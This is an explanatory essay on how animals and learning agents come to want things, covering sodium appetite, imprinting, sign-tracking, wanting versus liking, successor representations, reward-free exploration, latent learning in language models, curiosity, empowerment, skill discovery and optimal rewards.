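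*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* keeps reward at the centre of the explanation by modelling an agent whose reward depends on how far its body is from a healthy set point. The same mouthful of salt can therefore be punishing or rewarding, depending on how much sodium the body already has. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching pattern in dopamine, a chemical messenger closely involved in motivation. When normal rats taste salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons falls below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it peaks. The model explains well why salt tastes good to a depleted rat. To explain why the rat approaches the lever before tasting anything, the model would also have to include an agent that predicts the taste from the lever and evaluates that prediction in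 light of the body's current state.

### Why a thirsty rat needs a taste and a salt-starved one does not

The difference is usually explained by saying that cues and actions work by separate routes. Burton and Balleine hold that bodily state directly affects an animal's responses to cues, but affects goal-directed actions only after the animal has consumed the outcome in that state. Robinson and Berridge's rats responded to a cue and did not have to do anything to get the salt. In Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment, the lever had always preceded the taste of sodium, so it was a cue for sodium as well as a tool for getting it, and the lever-pressing is not a clear counterexample. As Robinson and Berridge acknowledge, other experimenters have found that rats newly short of sodium fail to pursue actions that would bring them salt.

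*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, suggests that the deciding factor is how soon the outcome comes. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, eight seconds after the lever had appeared. A rat in an incentive-learning experiment had to press a lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap before it could eat. Balleine noticed in his first study that rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap. A simple split between cues and actions does not predict this, because pressing the lever and opening the flap are both actions. The flap may have smelled of food, which would make it a cue too, but the post cites a more systematic study from 1995 in which incentive learning again mattered more for distant consequences than for nearly immediate ones.

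These explanations overlap, because the last thing an animal does before eating usually happens in front of the strongest cues for food. Under either one, current need immediately affects behavior close to the outcome, while the earlier steps, which make up most of a plan, depend on the value the animal remembers the outcome having.

### A chick and a plastic cylinder

In the experiments so far, the animal already had some use for the outcome, even if it had to discover how much. A newly hatched chick, by contrast, has to become attached to something it has never seen. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes filial imprinting as learning by exposure alone. During a sensitive period early in life, the young bird learns what an object, usually a parent, looks like, and from then on recognizes and selectively approaches it. Some mammals form such attachments too, and *Filial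 Imprinting* notes that guinea pigs imprint on smells.

In the laboratory, chicks imprint on plastic cylinders and on images on a computer screen. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, looking at a conspicuous object for 15 minutes can be enough. The chick doesn't need food or warmth as a reward for approaching the object. It will still work to get near it, and experimenters have measured the strength of the attachment by counting how many times the chick turns a running wheel.

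A newly hatched chick already prefers some objects to others. Movement and sound attract it most, as *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports, and researchers have also found inborn preferences for certain sizes, shapes and colours. But *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* found no preference for slow movement in chicks with no visual experience. Chicks form a stronger preference for the object they imprint on if they were already inclined to approach it.

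The chick inherits a readiness to attach itself to something and a rough filter for what that thing should be like. Experience determines the particular object. In a farmyard the filter works well enough because the large, noisy, moving thing beside a new chick is almost always a hen. In a laboratory, a cylinder can pass the same filter, and nothing in the chick's experience there would show it that this was a mistake.

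### When the signal becomes the prize

Adult animals can also come to want new things, and the errors in this process are easier to see. Suppose a lever slides out of a wall a few seconds before food drops into a trough, and the food comes whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the trough and wait, which researchers call goal-tracking. Others go to the lever and sniff and gnaw it, which is called sign-tracking. Pigeons also sign-track.

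Whether an animal sign-tracks depends partly on the animal and partly on the cue. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* points out that a lever, which a rat can approach and handle, encourages sign-tracking, while more diffuse cues and tastier foods encourage goal-tracking. This is a reason to be cautious about treating "sign-tracker" as a personality type. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, rats that had earlier tested as goal-trackers were drawn to the salt lever as much as the sign-trackers were.

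Researchers can test whether a sign-tracker approaches the lever only because it expects food by making the food less valuable. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that this reduced the rats' interest in the trough but not in the lever. Other researchers have since disputed this finding, as *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* also lists the status of the reward and the animal's bodily drive among the things that sign-tracking depends on. The lever's attraction is probably only partly independent of the food's value.

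In a related experiment, described in Rigoli's *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), Parkinson and colleagues tested whether rats would work for a cue that signals reward, even without the reward. They first showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar solution, then paired the solution with a drug that causes sickness. When the rats were later given a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, not just as a means to sugar.

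Another possibility is that the rats pressed because they had not tasted the sugar since falling ill and still valued it. Lopez and colleagues mention that, in incentive-learning experiments, making a food sickening changes how hard rats work for it only once they have encountered it again. If the sugar was repeatedly paired with the drug, however, the rats would have tasted it again after first falling ill, and Rigoli's reading is the better one.

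An experiment by Rescorla strengthens Rigoli's case. He taught animals that a visual cue predicted food, then that a tone predicted the visual cue, with no food in the second stage. When he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but continued to respond to the tone. The tone seems to have had a value that no longer depended on food. Rescorla measured a conditioned response and did not test whether the animals would work to hear the tone, so this is weaker evidence of a want than Parkinson's lever experiment.

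Sign-tracking is the nearest thing in animals to a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal during training but can diverge from it later. For example, a robot might head for the lamp that was always lit beside its food, even when the food is elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because no designer intended the rat to want food, so we have to judge the lever a poor substitute by the rat's own nutrition.

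### Is wanting something different from liking it?

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean incentive salience, the pull that makes a cue or a reward hard to ignore and attractive to approach. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the thing. They gauge it in rats by their reactions to tastes, since rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sweet tastes and gape at disgusting ones. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the existing research and added a new study of animals depleted of dopamine. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards "wanted" but is not responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them. On this view an animal can want something intensely without liking it much, which they think happens in addiction.

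*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the theory to two earlier psychologists. Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of the reward it predicts. Frederick Toates added that the cue's power to motivate depends on the animal's current state, just as food is more pleasant to a hungry person.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls treats wanting and liking as two aspects of a single system of value. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, he argues that a person likes a reward on receiving it and wants it beforehand according to its expected value. If a meal is worth 10 and there is an even chance of getting it, its expected value is 5. Someone can then want the meal moderately and enjoy it fully when it comes, without a separate system for each. Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation,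 Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that wanting normally follows reward value, and that many reported separations between wanting and liking come from artificial interference with dopamine.

Rolls's main example is satiety. People who have eaten their fill of one food rate its pleasantness as zero and stop trying to get it, with no further learning. This need not contradict the finding that rats went on pressing for a drink they did not need, because people who eat their fill of a food taste it while full, and those rats had not yet tasted the drink when they didn't need it.

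The salt experiment separates "wanting" from "liking" less clearly than its title might suggest. More than 80% of the depleted rats also made "liking" faces at the salt lever, near the end of its appearances and before they had tasted any salt, so wanting and liking changed together, as Rolls would expect. The result is evidence against theories in which wanting comes from stored reward, but a rat that predicted saltiness and calculated its current value would behave the same way.

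Sign-tracking provides better evidence for a separate "wanting". Sign-trackers and goal-trackers both learn that the lever predicts food. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* reports that the burst of dopamine moves from the food to the lever only in sign-trackers, and that blocking dopamine disrupts learning in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers. If dopamine only measured how much reward a cue predicts, the burst should move in both groups. So a cue can attract one animal more than another even when both have learned the same prediction. This does not show that animals commonly want what they do not like, and Rolls's worry about artificial interference still has some force against that claim.

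### How much of a want is inborn?

Studies of young rats suggest that animals have to learn some of their wants, even if evolution supplies others, such as the appetite for sodium. Rats' bodies can detect dehydration very soon after birth, but *The Acquisition of an Appetite* found that at weaning age they do not seek water when dehydrated. They start to seek it only after they have experienced water while dehydrated, and one such experience can be enough. Burton and Balleine report the same for food. Rat pups that were short of food did not seek it unless they had eaten in that condition before, and other young rats ate too little to meet their needs the first time they went hungry.

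An adult rat's thirst therefore seems to be partly a learned want, even though the need behind it is innate. The LessWrong post suggests that the salt appetite is inborn because a lack of salt can kill, but a lack of water can kill too, so that cannot be the whole reason.

The inborn parts of a want are generally those closest to the body, such as detecting a deficit, reacting to a taste once it is in the mouth, and being drawn to things that move and make a noise. Sodium is unusual because the link between the deficit and its remedy is also inborn. Animals learn which places, cues and actions lead to an outcome, and they can do this even when they have no use for the outcome. A chick also learns which object to stay close to, and a sign-tracker comes to want an object that has only signalled a reward. An animal needs contact with the outcome mainly to set the value that guides actions some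 distance away from it. Until the animal has had that contact in its present state, it may work hard for something it no longer needs.

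## Can an artificial agent learn about its world before it has a goal?

The rats that had explored Seward's T-maze ran to the correct side as soon as they had found food in one of its end boxes, although that run had never led to food before. Many standard learning algorithms cannot do this. An agent that stores only how much reward has followed each move records only zeros in an empty maze, so it has to start learning from scratch when food appears. To benefit from exploring, an artificial agent has to store information that does not depend on reward but can be combined with a reward later.

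### A table of where each place leads

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed storing a successor representation, a table of how often an agent will visit each state from any given starting state, with later visits counting for less.

The table follows from the definition of return. Take an agent with a fixed policy, and let T hold the probability that it goes from each state to each other state in a single move. T² then holds the probabilities for two moves, T³ for three, and so on. If r lists the reward in each state, the agent can expect r immediately, γTr one move later and γ²T²r two moves later. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals learn about several types of reward, adds these up and groups the terms:

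V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

Here V is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state, and I stands for the starting state itself, before any move. M, the sum in brackets, is the successor representation. Multiplying M by γT gives every term of the sum except the first, so M − γTM = I, and therefore

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

M contains no reward term, so an agent can learn it in a maze without rewards. Suppose an agent in the four-position T-maze walks up the stem, turns left or right with equal probability, and finishes its run at the end of that arm. From the junction, it has a 0.5 chance of being at the left end one move later. With γ at 0.9, that counts as 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 visits.

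| Starting from | Foot | Junction | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | 1 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Junction | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Left end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter puts the agent in the left end, where it finds food worth 10, and then returns it to the start. The reward list is now 10 for the left end and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the table by this list gives a value of 10 for the left end, 0 for the right end, 4.5 for the junction and 4.05 for the foot. At the junction, the agent compares the values of the two ends, 10 and 0, and turns left on its first try. If the food later moves to the right end, the agent changes two numbers in the reward list and turns right.

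The 4.5 is too low, since an agent that always turned left could expect 9 from the junction. M describes where the random walker goes, but a sensible agent would move differently once it knew about the food. The error is harmless in this maze because the left end still has the higher value.

The agent doesn't have to know T or invert anything. Each time it moves from a state s to a state s′, it can adjust its row for s a little:

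M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment, and 1(s = j) is 1 if j is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. Algorithms that learn values directly use the same rule with reward in place of visits. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) places the method between two older ones. An agent that stores values it has already computed acts quickly but adapts slowly, while an agent that stores only one-step transitions can adapt to any change but has to plan every time. The successor representation avoids most of this planning and leaves the reward unspecified.

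### Moved food and moved walls

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) divides Tolman's experiments into those that change where the reward is, such as latent learning, and those that change which moves are possible, such as blocking a path. An agent with a successor representation adapts immediately to a change of reward, but generally not to a change in the layout.

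A slightly longer T-maze shows why. Each arm has a near, a middle and a far position, food worth 10 is at the far left, and the agent walks straight down whichever arm it enters. From the near left position it has 0.9² = 0.81 discounted visits to the food, so that position is worth 8.1 and the near right position is worth 0. The experimenter then moves the walls so that the middle left leads to the far right, and the middle right to the far left. The experimenter puts the agent at each middle position several times, and it corrects those two rows of its table. It has not returned to the near positions, so their rows are out of date and their values are still 8.1 and 0. At the junction it therefore turns left and misses the food. An agent that had stored T would replace the two changed links and work out the rest correctly.

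Ida Momennejad and colleagues looked for this weakness in people in 2017. Their participants watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and learned which opening picture led to the larger reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the links between pictures, and showed participants only the second and third pictures. Either swap made the other opening picture the better one. When asked again, the 58 participants changed their preference less and took longer to answer after a swap of links than after a swap of rewards.

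The researchers also tested whether people simply find links harder to learn than rewards. They had other participants walk through the rooms of a castle and, in one condition, added a large new reward that changed the best choice in a middle room but left all the links the same. A successor representation still fails here, because it records where the person used to go from that room. Participants had about as much trouble with this change as with changed links, so the difficulty of learning links can't explain the results. They did partly adjust to both changes, which someone relying on the successor representation alone would not do. A mixture of the successor representation and ordinary planning fitted their choices best. How people learn the successor representation is less clear. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*,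 point out that researchers had mostly assumed a one-step rule like the one above without testing it, and use reaction times to compare it with alternatives.

Because M depends on the agent's policy, how the agent explores also matters. Karn and Munn found that rats learned a maze faster if their earlier, unrewarded runs had ended at the future food site than if experimenters had removed them from wherever they were in the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reproduced this with simulated agents. The agents had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it, in an open grid or a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze. Once the goal held a reward, agents that had explored reached it sooner than those that had not, and those whose unrewarded trials had ended at the goal did best. A different algorithm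 that learned values by replaying stored experience did not show this difference between ways of exploring.

The most successful group of agents had received a hint, because someone who knew where the reward would be had ended their trials there. By the time the reward appeared, their tables already favoured moves towards it. Blodgett's rats may have received the same hint, since their unrewarded runs ended at the goal box. The agents that kept exploring whether or not they reached the goal are a fairer test of learning without a goal, and they also outperformed the agents that had not explored.

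### Preparing for any reward

A random walker can take a very long time to reach the far corners of a large maze. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) studies how an agent should explore, and for how long, when it could later be given any reward function. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must work out a policy from what it has recorded, without acting again. The aim is to guarantee that, with high probability, the policy's expected return is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible, whatever the reward function. The method's sample complexity is the number of exploration episodes this takes.

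The agent has to try every action in every state it could reach reasonably often, because any of them might matter. It can ignore states it could hardly ever reach, since a reward there would add little to its return. This exploration takes a lot of data. With 1,000 states and four actions, there are four million transition probabilities to estimate. The error in each estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so measuring a probability of one half to within five percentage points takes about 100 tries, and measuring it to within one point takes about 2,500. Halving ε therefore takes roughly four times as many episodes. An agent that knew the reward beforehand could skip the parts of the maze that didn't affect its return.

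*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the method to larger worlds by describing states with a limited number of shared features. During exploration, its agent rewards itself for going where its estimates are most uncertain. "Reward-free" means only that nobody else supplies a reward, since the agent still needs something like curiosity to reach the less accessible parts of its world.

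In *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021), the agent must plan using only its estimated world model, without its records. It can use any planning method. If the resulting policy is within some margin of the best policy for the model, it is within ε plus that margin of the best policy for the real world. So an accurate enough world model alone can prepare an agent for any reward, provided the world doesn't change.

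These guarantees also assume that the agent can start again after each episode, which a robot that had broken Alice's vase could not do.

### Policies that wait for a reward

An agent with a world model still has to plan whenever it gets a new reward. The forward-backward representations introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) let it do most of that planning in advance. Unlike a successor representation, which covers one policy, a forward-backward representation covers a family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers, z.

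The agent learns two functions. The forward function F(s, a, z) summarizes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The backward function B summarizes how to reach each state. Training adjusts them until F multiplied by B gives the discounted visits M for every policy in the family. Each policy z must also choose the action that makes F(s, a, z) multiplied by z largest.

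When a reward r arrives, the agent computes z = Br, which means adding up the B of every state in proportion to the reward there. (The full definition also weights states by how common they are in the data.) The value of an action under policy z is then

Q = Mr = FᵀBr = Fᵀz

where ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Policy z already chooses the action with the largest Fᵀz, so no single change to its choices could improve it, and a policy like that is optimal. The agent can follow it without further training.

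In the original T-maze, lists of two numbers are enough to represent food at either end. Let B be (1, 0) for the left end, (0, 1) for the right end and (0, 0) elsewhere. At the junction, F is (0.9, 0) for turning left and (0, 0.9) for turning right. If food worth 4 is on the left and food worth 6 is on the right, z is (4, 6), turning left is worth 3.6, turning right is worth 5.4, and the agent goes right. If the food is at the junction, z is (0, 0) and all actions tie, because two numbers are too few to represent that reward. Longer lists can represent more rewards, but if there is no reward, z is zero and all actions tie, however long the list is.

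Learning F and B is harder than using them, because F has to predict the behaviour of policies that themselves depend on F. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) avoids this circularity by taking each next action in training from recorded data, so F and B describe only the behaviour that produced the data. It then derives a policy for each z from F. The T-maze agent did something similar when it used a random walker's table to choose a better turn. A single improvement of this kind may not produce the best policy in a harder maze. The data also have to cover the relevant places, because the agent has no information about rooms that nobody entered.

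### Language models that practise without marks

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that language models also show latent learning. They used GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes several answers to each question. The method gives each answer a reward, then calculates its advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

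In the unrewarded phase, nobody checks the answers and every advantage is 1. The objective for each token is then

min(ρ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) − βD

where ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets how much that counts. Training averages this over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. The effect is to encourage the model to repeat whatever it wrote, right or wrong, up to a limit.

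The models answered questions from six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the best average score for each, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
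| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without reward, and every model did at least slightly better with both phases than with reward alone. Results on operating computers and phones were less consistent. On one phone benchmark, a 3B Qwen model went from choosing the right type of action 38.3% of the time to 67.3% without reward, above the 54.7% it reached with reward alone. A 7B model gained only two percentage points on the same measure, and its score on a test of locating items on a screen fell from 78.4% to 77.3%.

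The advantage from practising first is small, between 0.4 and 3.1 points in mathematics. Qwen 1.5B shows the largest advantage, but about 2.5 of its 3.1 points come from five extra correct answers on two contests with only 30 and 40 questions. Choosing the best average for each model may also have inflated the gains by chance. The settings list 500 steps for both kinds of training, so models that went through both may have had more training in total.

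The gains before reward are larger, but some of them may have little to do with mathematics. Llama 8B rose from 23.0% to 64.4% on a set of school arithmetic problems but stayed at zero on a hard contest. Its training included no information about which answers were right, so it could probably already solve many of the arithmetic problems and became better at finishing its answers or putting them in a form the grader could read. The prompts for the Qwen models specified a format for the final answer and the Llama prompts did not, which fits the Llama models' larger gains. Xiong and colleagues did not separate formatting from reasoning, so this explanation is a guess.

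The objective also favours short answers, even though this phase has no reward. Because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, the pushes towards different answers would otherwise cancel out on average. But the objective divides by the length of each answer, which gives every token in a short answer a bigger push. While the new and old policies are still the same, the average update, leaving aside the penalty D, is exactly what the model would get from a reward of 1 divided by the answer's length. This preference for short answers could raise scores by itself if some models had been running past the limit of 3,072 tokens before giving an answer.

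Xiong and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the improvement. It assumes that the more useful a token is, the more probable it is under the old policy relative to the reference model. At the start of training the old policy and the reference model are the same, and the paper's formula for the updated policy returns that model unchanged. For a later stage, suppose the reference model is right 50% of the time and the old policy 80%, with ε at 0.2. The formula then gives an updated policy that is right 76% of the time, which is better than the reference model, as the theorem states, but worse than the old policy. This contradicts Xiong and colleagues' further claim, in the proof, that the update improves on the old policy. The theorem shows that the update can keep part of an earlier improvement, but not how that improvement began.

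The timing of the improvement also weakens the parallel with Blodgett's rats. His rats improved little before they found food and a great deal immediately after, while Llama 8B improved a great deal before it received rewards and ended up only 0.7 points ahead of the model that had always had them. A rat exploring a maze also learns new facts, such as where a passage leads. In the mathematics experiments, the model saw only questions and its own unmarked answers, so it got no information about whether it was right. The results are better evidence that practice can make a model use its existing abilities more consistently.

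### Learning something and failing to reuse it

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can use information for a purpose other than the one it learned it for, which is closer to what the rats did. They conclude that current learning methods mostly fail at this. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually say whom Plato taught. It can also say who taught Aristotle if the sentence is in its prompt. Otherwise it often can't, although it has learned both the fact and how to reverse such facts.

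Researchers trained small models from scratch to show this under controlled conditions. In one test, the models learned from 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 symbols to other symbols. They saw the complete codebooks and practised encoding messages with them, but the practice messages for some codebooks left out certain symbols. The models could recite the definitions of those symbols and could use them when the codebook was in the prompt. Without the codebook, they scored close to zero on messages made of those symbols. They also scored close to zero on reversed facts when they had not seen the reversed form in training.

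A maze experiment modelled on Tolman's gave a similar but less extreme result. The agent learned to go to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze on request, and passed the other five many times without ever having to go to them. It was then much worse at finding those five than the 15, even from new starting points. The agents trained by reinforcement learning also had to reconstruct everything they saw, so they had not simply ignored the five objects. The agents still scored above zero on those five because an agent can sometimes find an object by wandering.

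This does not contradict the successor representation results, because the two kinds of agent learned different things. An agent with a successor representation predicts its visits to every place, including places nobody has sent it. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned which move to make for each requested object. Reconstructing the view of a red sphere while passing it does not teach the agent how to get back to the sphere from the other side of the maze. Exploration helps later only if training makes the agent store the information it will need for a later goal.

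As a remedy, they put at least one relevant past episode into the model's context, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. This largely solved the codebook and reversal tests. It also significantly improved the search for neglected objects, though performance remained well below that for practised ones. Adding only irrelevant episodes did not help much. The models also had to learn how to use the episodes. When their training contained no examples of using one part of a document to complete another, the models scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on the codebooks, even with the relevant episode in context.

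Lampinen and colleagues compare this to episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which in animals depends heavily on the hippocampus. Damage to the hippocampus prevents latent learning in some experiments but not in others, and the mutant mice that learned a labyrinth without a hippocampus also cast doubt on whether it is always necessary. Language models don't always need to look back either, and they do better when associations point to the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles are birds and that other birds have wings can infer that eagles have wings.

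The researchers chose the relevant episodes themselves, so the experiments show what a good memory could do if the agent always knew where to look. An agent could avoid searching its memory later by rehearsing routes to many possible goals while it explores, but it would have to guess which goals might matter. An agent that keeps its experiences can wait until it has a goal and then search for the experiences that help.

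## What does an agent pursue when nobody has set it a task?

An agent without a goal yet needs a better guide than random wandering, so researchers often give it an intrinsic motivation. This is a number that the agent computes from its own learning or control and maximizes as if it were a reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the use of reinforcement learning for this purpose to the early 1990s, when Schmidhuber used it to imitate curiosity.

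### Curiosity and the flickering lamp

In the version of curiosity that Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent predicts what it will see after each action and earns more the worse its prediction turns out. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the reward as

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where x is what the agent sees now, a is its action and x′ is what it sees next. φ (phi) is a network that boils an image down to a short list of features, and p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the features that then appeared. In practice they use the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.

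Suppose an agent in the T-maze doesn't know where a left turn at the junction leads and considers the two ends equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, its first left turn gives it a reward of 1 bit. Once it has learned the layout, the same turn gives no reward. Now suppose a lamp at the left end flickers on and off at random. Learning can't raise the probability of a correct prediction above one half, so the agent keeps getting 1 bit per look and has no reason to leave.

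Burda and colleagues trained curious agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without giving them the game score or telling them when a game had ended. (An end signal can reveal the objective, because in some games an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive.) In 75% of the Atari games, curious agents using the better of the study's two main ways of computing features outscored an agent that pressed buttons at random. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When both players in Pong were curious, their rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

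The agents also avoided dying, although nobody had penalized death. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, while running out of lives brings back the full wall that the agent has seen many times. Because the agent seeks unfamiliar patterns, it learns to keep the ball in play.

Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity works well in games because designers make them so that players see new things as they progress. If so, the scores partly reflect the design of the games.

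The researchers also tested the lamp problem in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last. An agent trained only on that reward never found it, while an agent that was also curious usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television that switched to a random channel whenever the agent pressed a button, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still eventually learned to reach the reward.

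One way around the problem is to change what the agent predicts. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) pass each observation through a network with fixed random weights and reward the agent for failing to predict the output. That output depends only on what the agent is seeing now, so a lamp with two states should soon stop producing a reward, though a television with endless new pictures might not. Combined with the game's own reward, this bonus produced the first agent to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Another option is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions, so that it gets no lasting reward from random events like coin tosses, which it can't learn to predict. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity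 helps most when the rewards for a task are rare or deceptive, because an agent that ignores them can still learn the skills it needs.

### Keeping options open

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a drive towards situations in which an agent's actions make the most difference to what it will sense later. They treat the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions, A, and "receives" a sensor reading, S, n moves later. Its empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

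E = max I(A; S)

I is the mutual information, the number of bits the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is taken over all the ways of assigning probabilities to action sequences. If each sequence fully determines its outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

In a single move in the T-maze, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring position. It can reach four positions from the junction, so its empowerment there is 2 bits, and two from either end, which gives 1 bit. It will therefore wait at the junction. The randomly flickering lamp no longer attracts it, because the lamp's state carries no information about what the agent did.

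If the agent can set a lamp at the left end to any of four colours, visible only from there, it has five outcomes at that end: the four colours and a return to the junction. Its empowerment there is log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, so it will move to the lamp even if nobody needs the light. Klyubin and colleagues accept results like this. They hold that an animal living in the dark that can make a flash visible to its own eyes should keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they are useful.

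The argument for empowerment is that having more options usually goes with doing well. Strong Othello players look for positions that give them many possible moves, and money gives a person more opportunities. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) add that the agent must be able to sense its control as well as have it. It doesn't have to use that control, so an agent that maximizes empowerment could sit forever beside a lamp it controls without changing the lamp's colour.

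### Skills that are easy to tell apart

Skill discovery gives an agent a repertoire of behaviours that it can draw on when a task arrives. At the start of each run the agent receives a random label, z, and training maximizes the mutual information between the label and the states the agent visits:

I(S; Z) = the average of log p(s | z) − log p(s)

The best-known method of this kind is DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). It trains a second network to guess the label from the agent's state, and the agent gets more reward when the guess is good. If the agent always goes to the left end of the T-maze with label 1 and the right end with label 2, the end it reaches reveals the label and the score is 1 bit. If it goes left with both labels, the score is 0.

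Even two skills that end one step apart can score a full bit of mutual information, so the agent may have little reason to go far. According to *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026), newer methods replace mutual information with a distance measure, which encourages the agent to explore more widely.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well skills learned through mutual information prepare an agent for an unknown reward. They proved that each skill is the best policy for some reward, but the skills generally don't include the best policy for every reward. Adding more skill labels can't fully solve this, because beyond a certain number they only produce duplicate skills.

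For example, suppose a slippery maze allows three policies, and only where each run ends counts. Heading left takes the agent to the left end 90% of the time and leaves it at the junction 10% of the time, and heading right does the same on the other side. Hesitating takes it to each end 40% of the time and leaves it at the junction 20% of the time. If someone later rewards ending at the junction, hesitating is the best policy. But the agent never learns to hesitate, because heading left and heading right equally often scores 0.9 bits, and mixing in any hesitation lowers the score.

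Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. Suppose an adversary picks the reward after the agent has practised. The agent's loss is the reward it still misses after adapting, plus a penalty for how far it shifts the distribution of states it visits. The starting distribution that minimizes the worst possible loss is the average of the skills' state distributions. This assumes that the agent can adapt exactly, without gathering data or estimating anything, so the theorem supports practising varied behaviour more than it supports any particular training method.

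### Who chooses the drive?

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the choice of drive as a problem in its own right, now known as the optimal reward problem. Let F(h) be the designer's score for an agent's whole history h. The designer looks for the internal reward that leads to the best score:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)], given that the agent learns from r

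For an agent with unlimited powers of learning and planning, no reward would work better than F itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward can improve the performance of an agent with limited powers.

Suppose a designer counts only meals, and the agent can't eat while thirsty. Water is two moves from the food, and the agent plans four moves ahead. Walking to the water, drinking, walking back and eating takes six moves, so an agent rewarded only for meals sees no benefit in setting off. A small reward for relieving thirst is only three moves away, so the agent goes to the water and drinks, and from there the food is within its planning range. The designer therefore gets more meals from an agent that also wants to drink.

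Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) found in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* that teams can also perform better when agents have individual rewards than when every agent is given the team's own reward.

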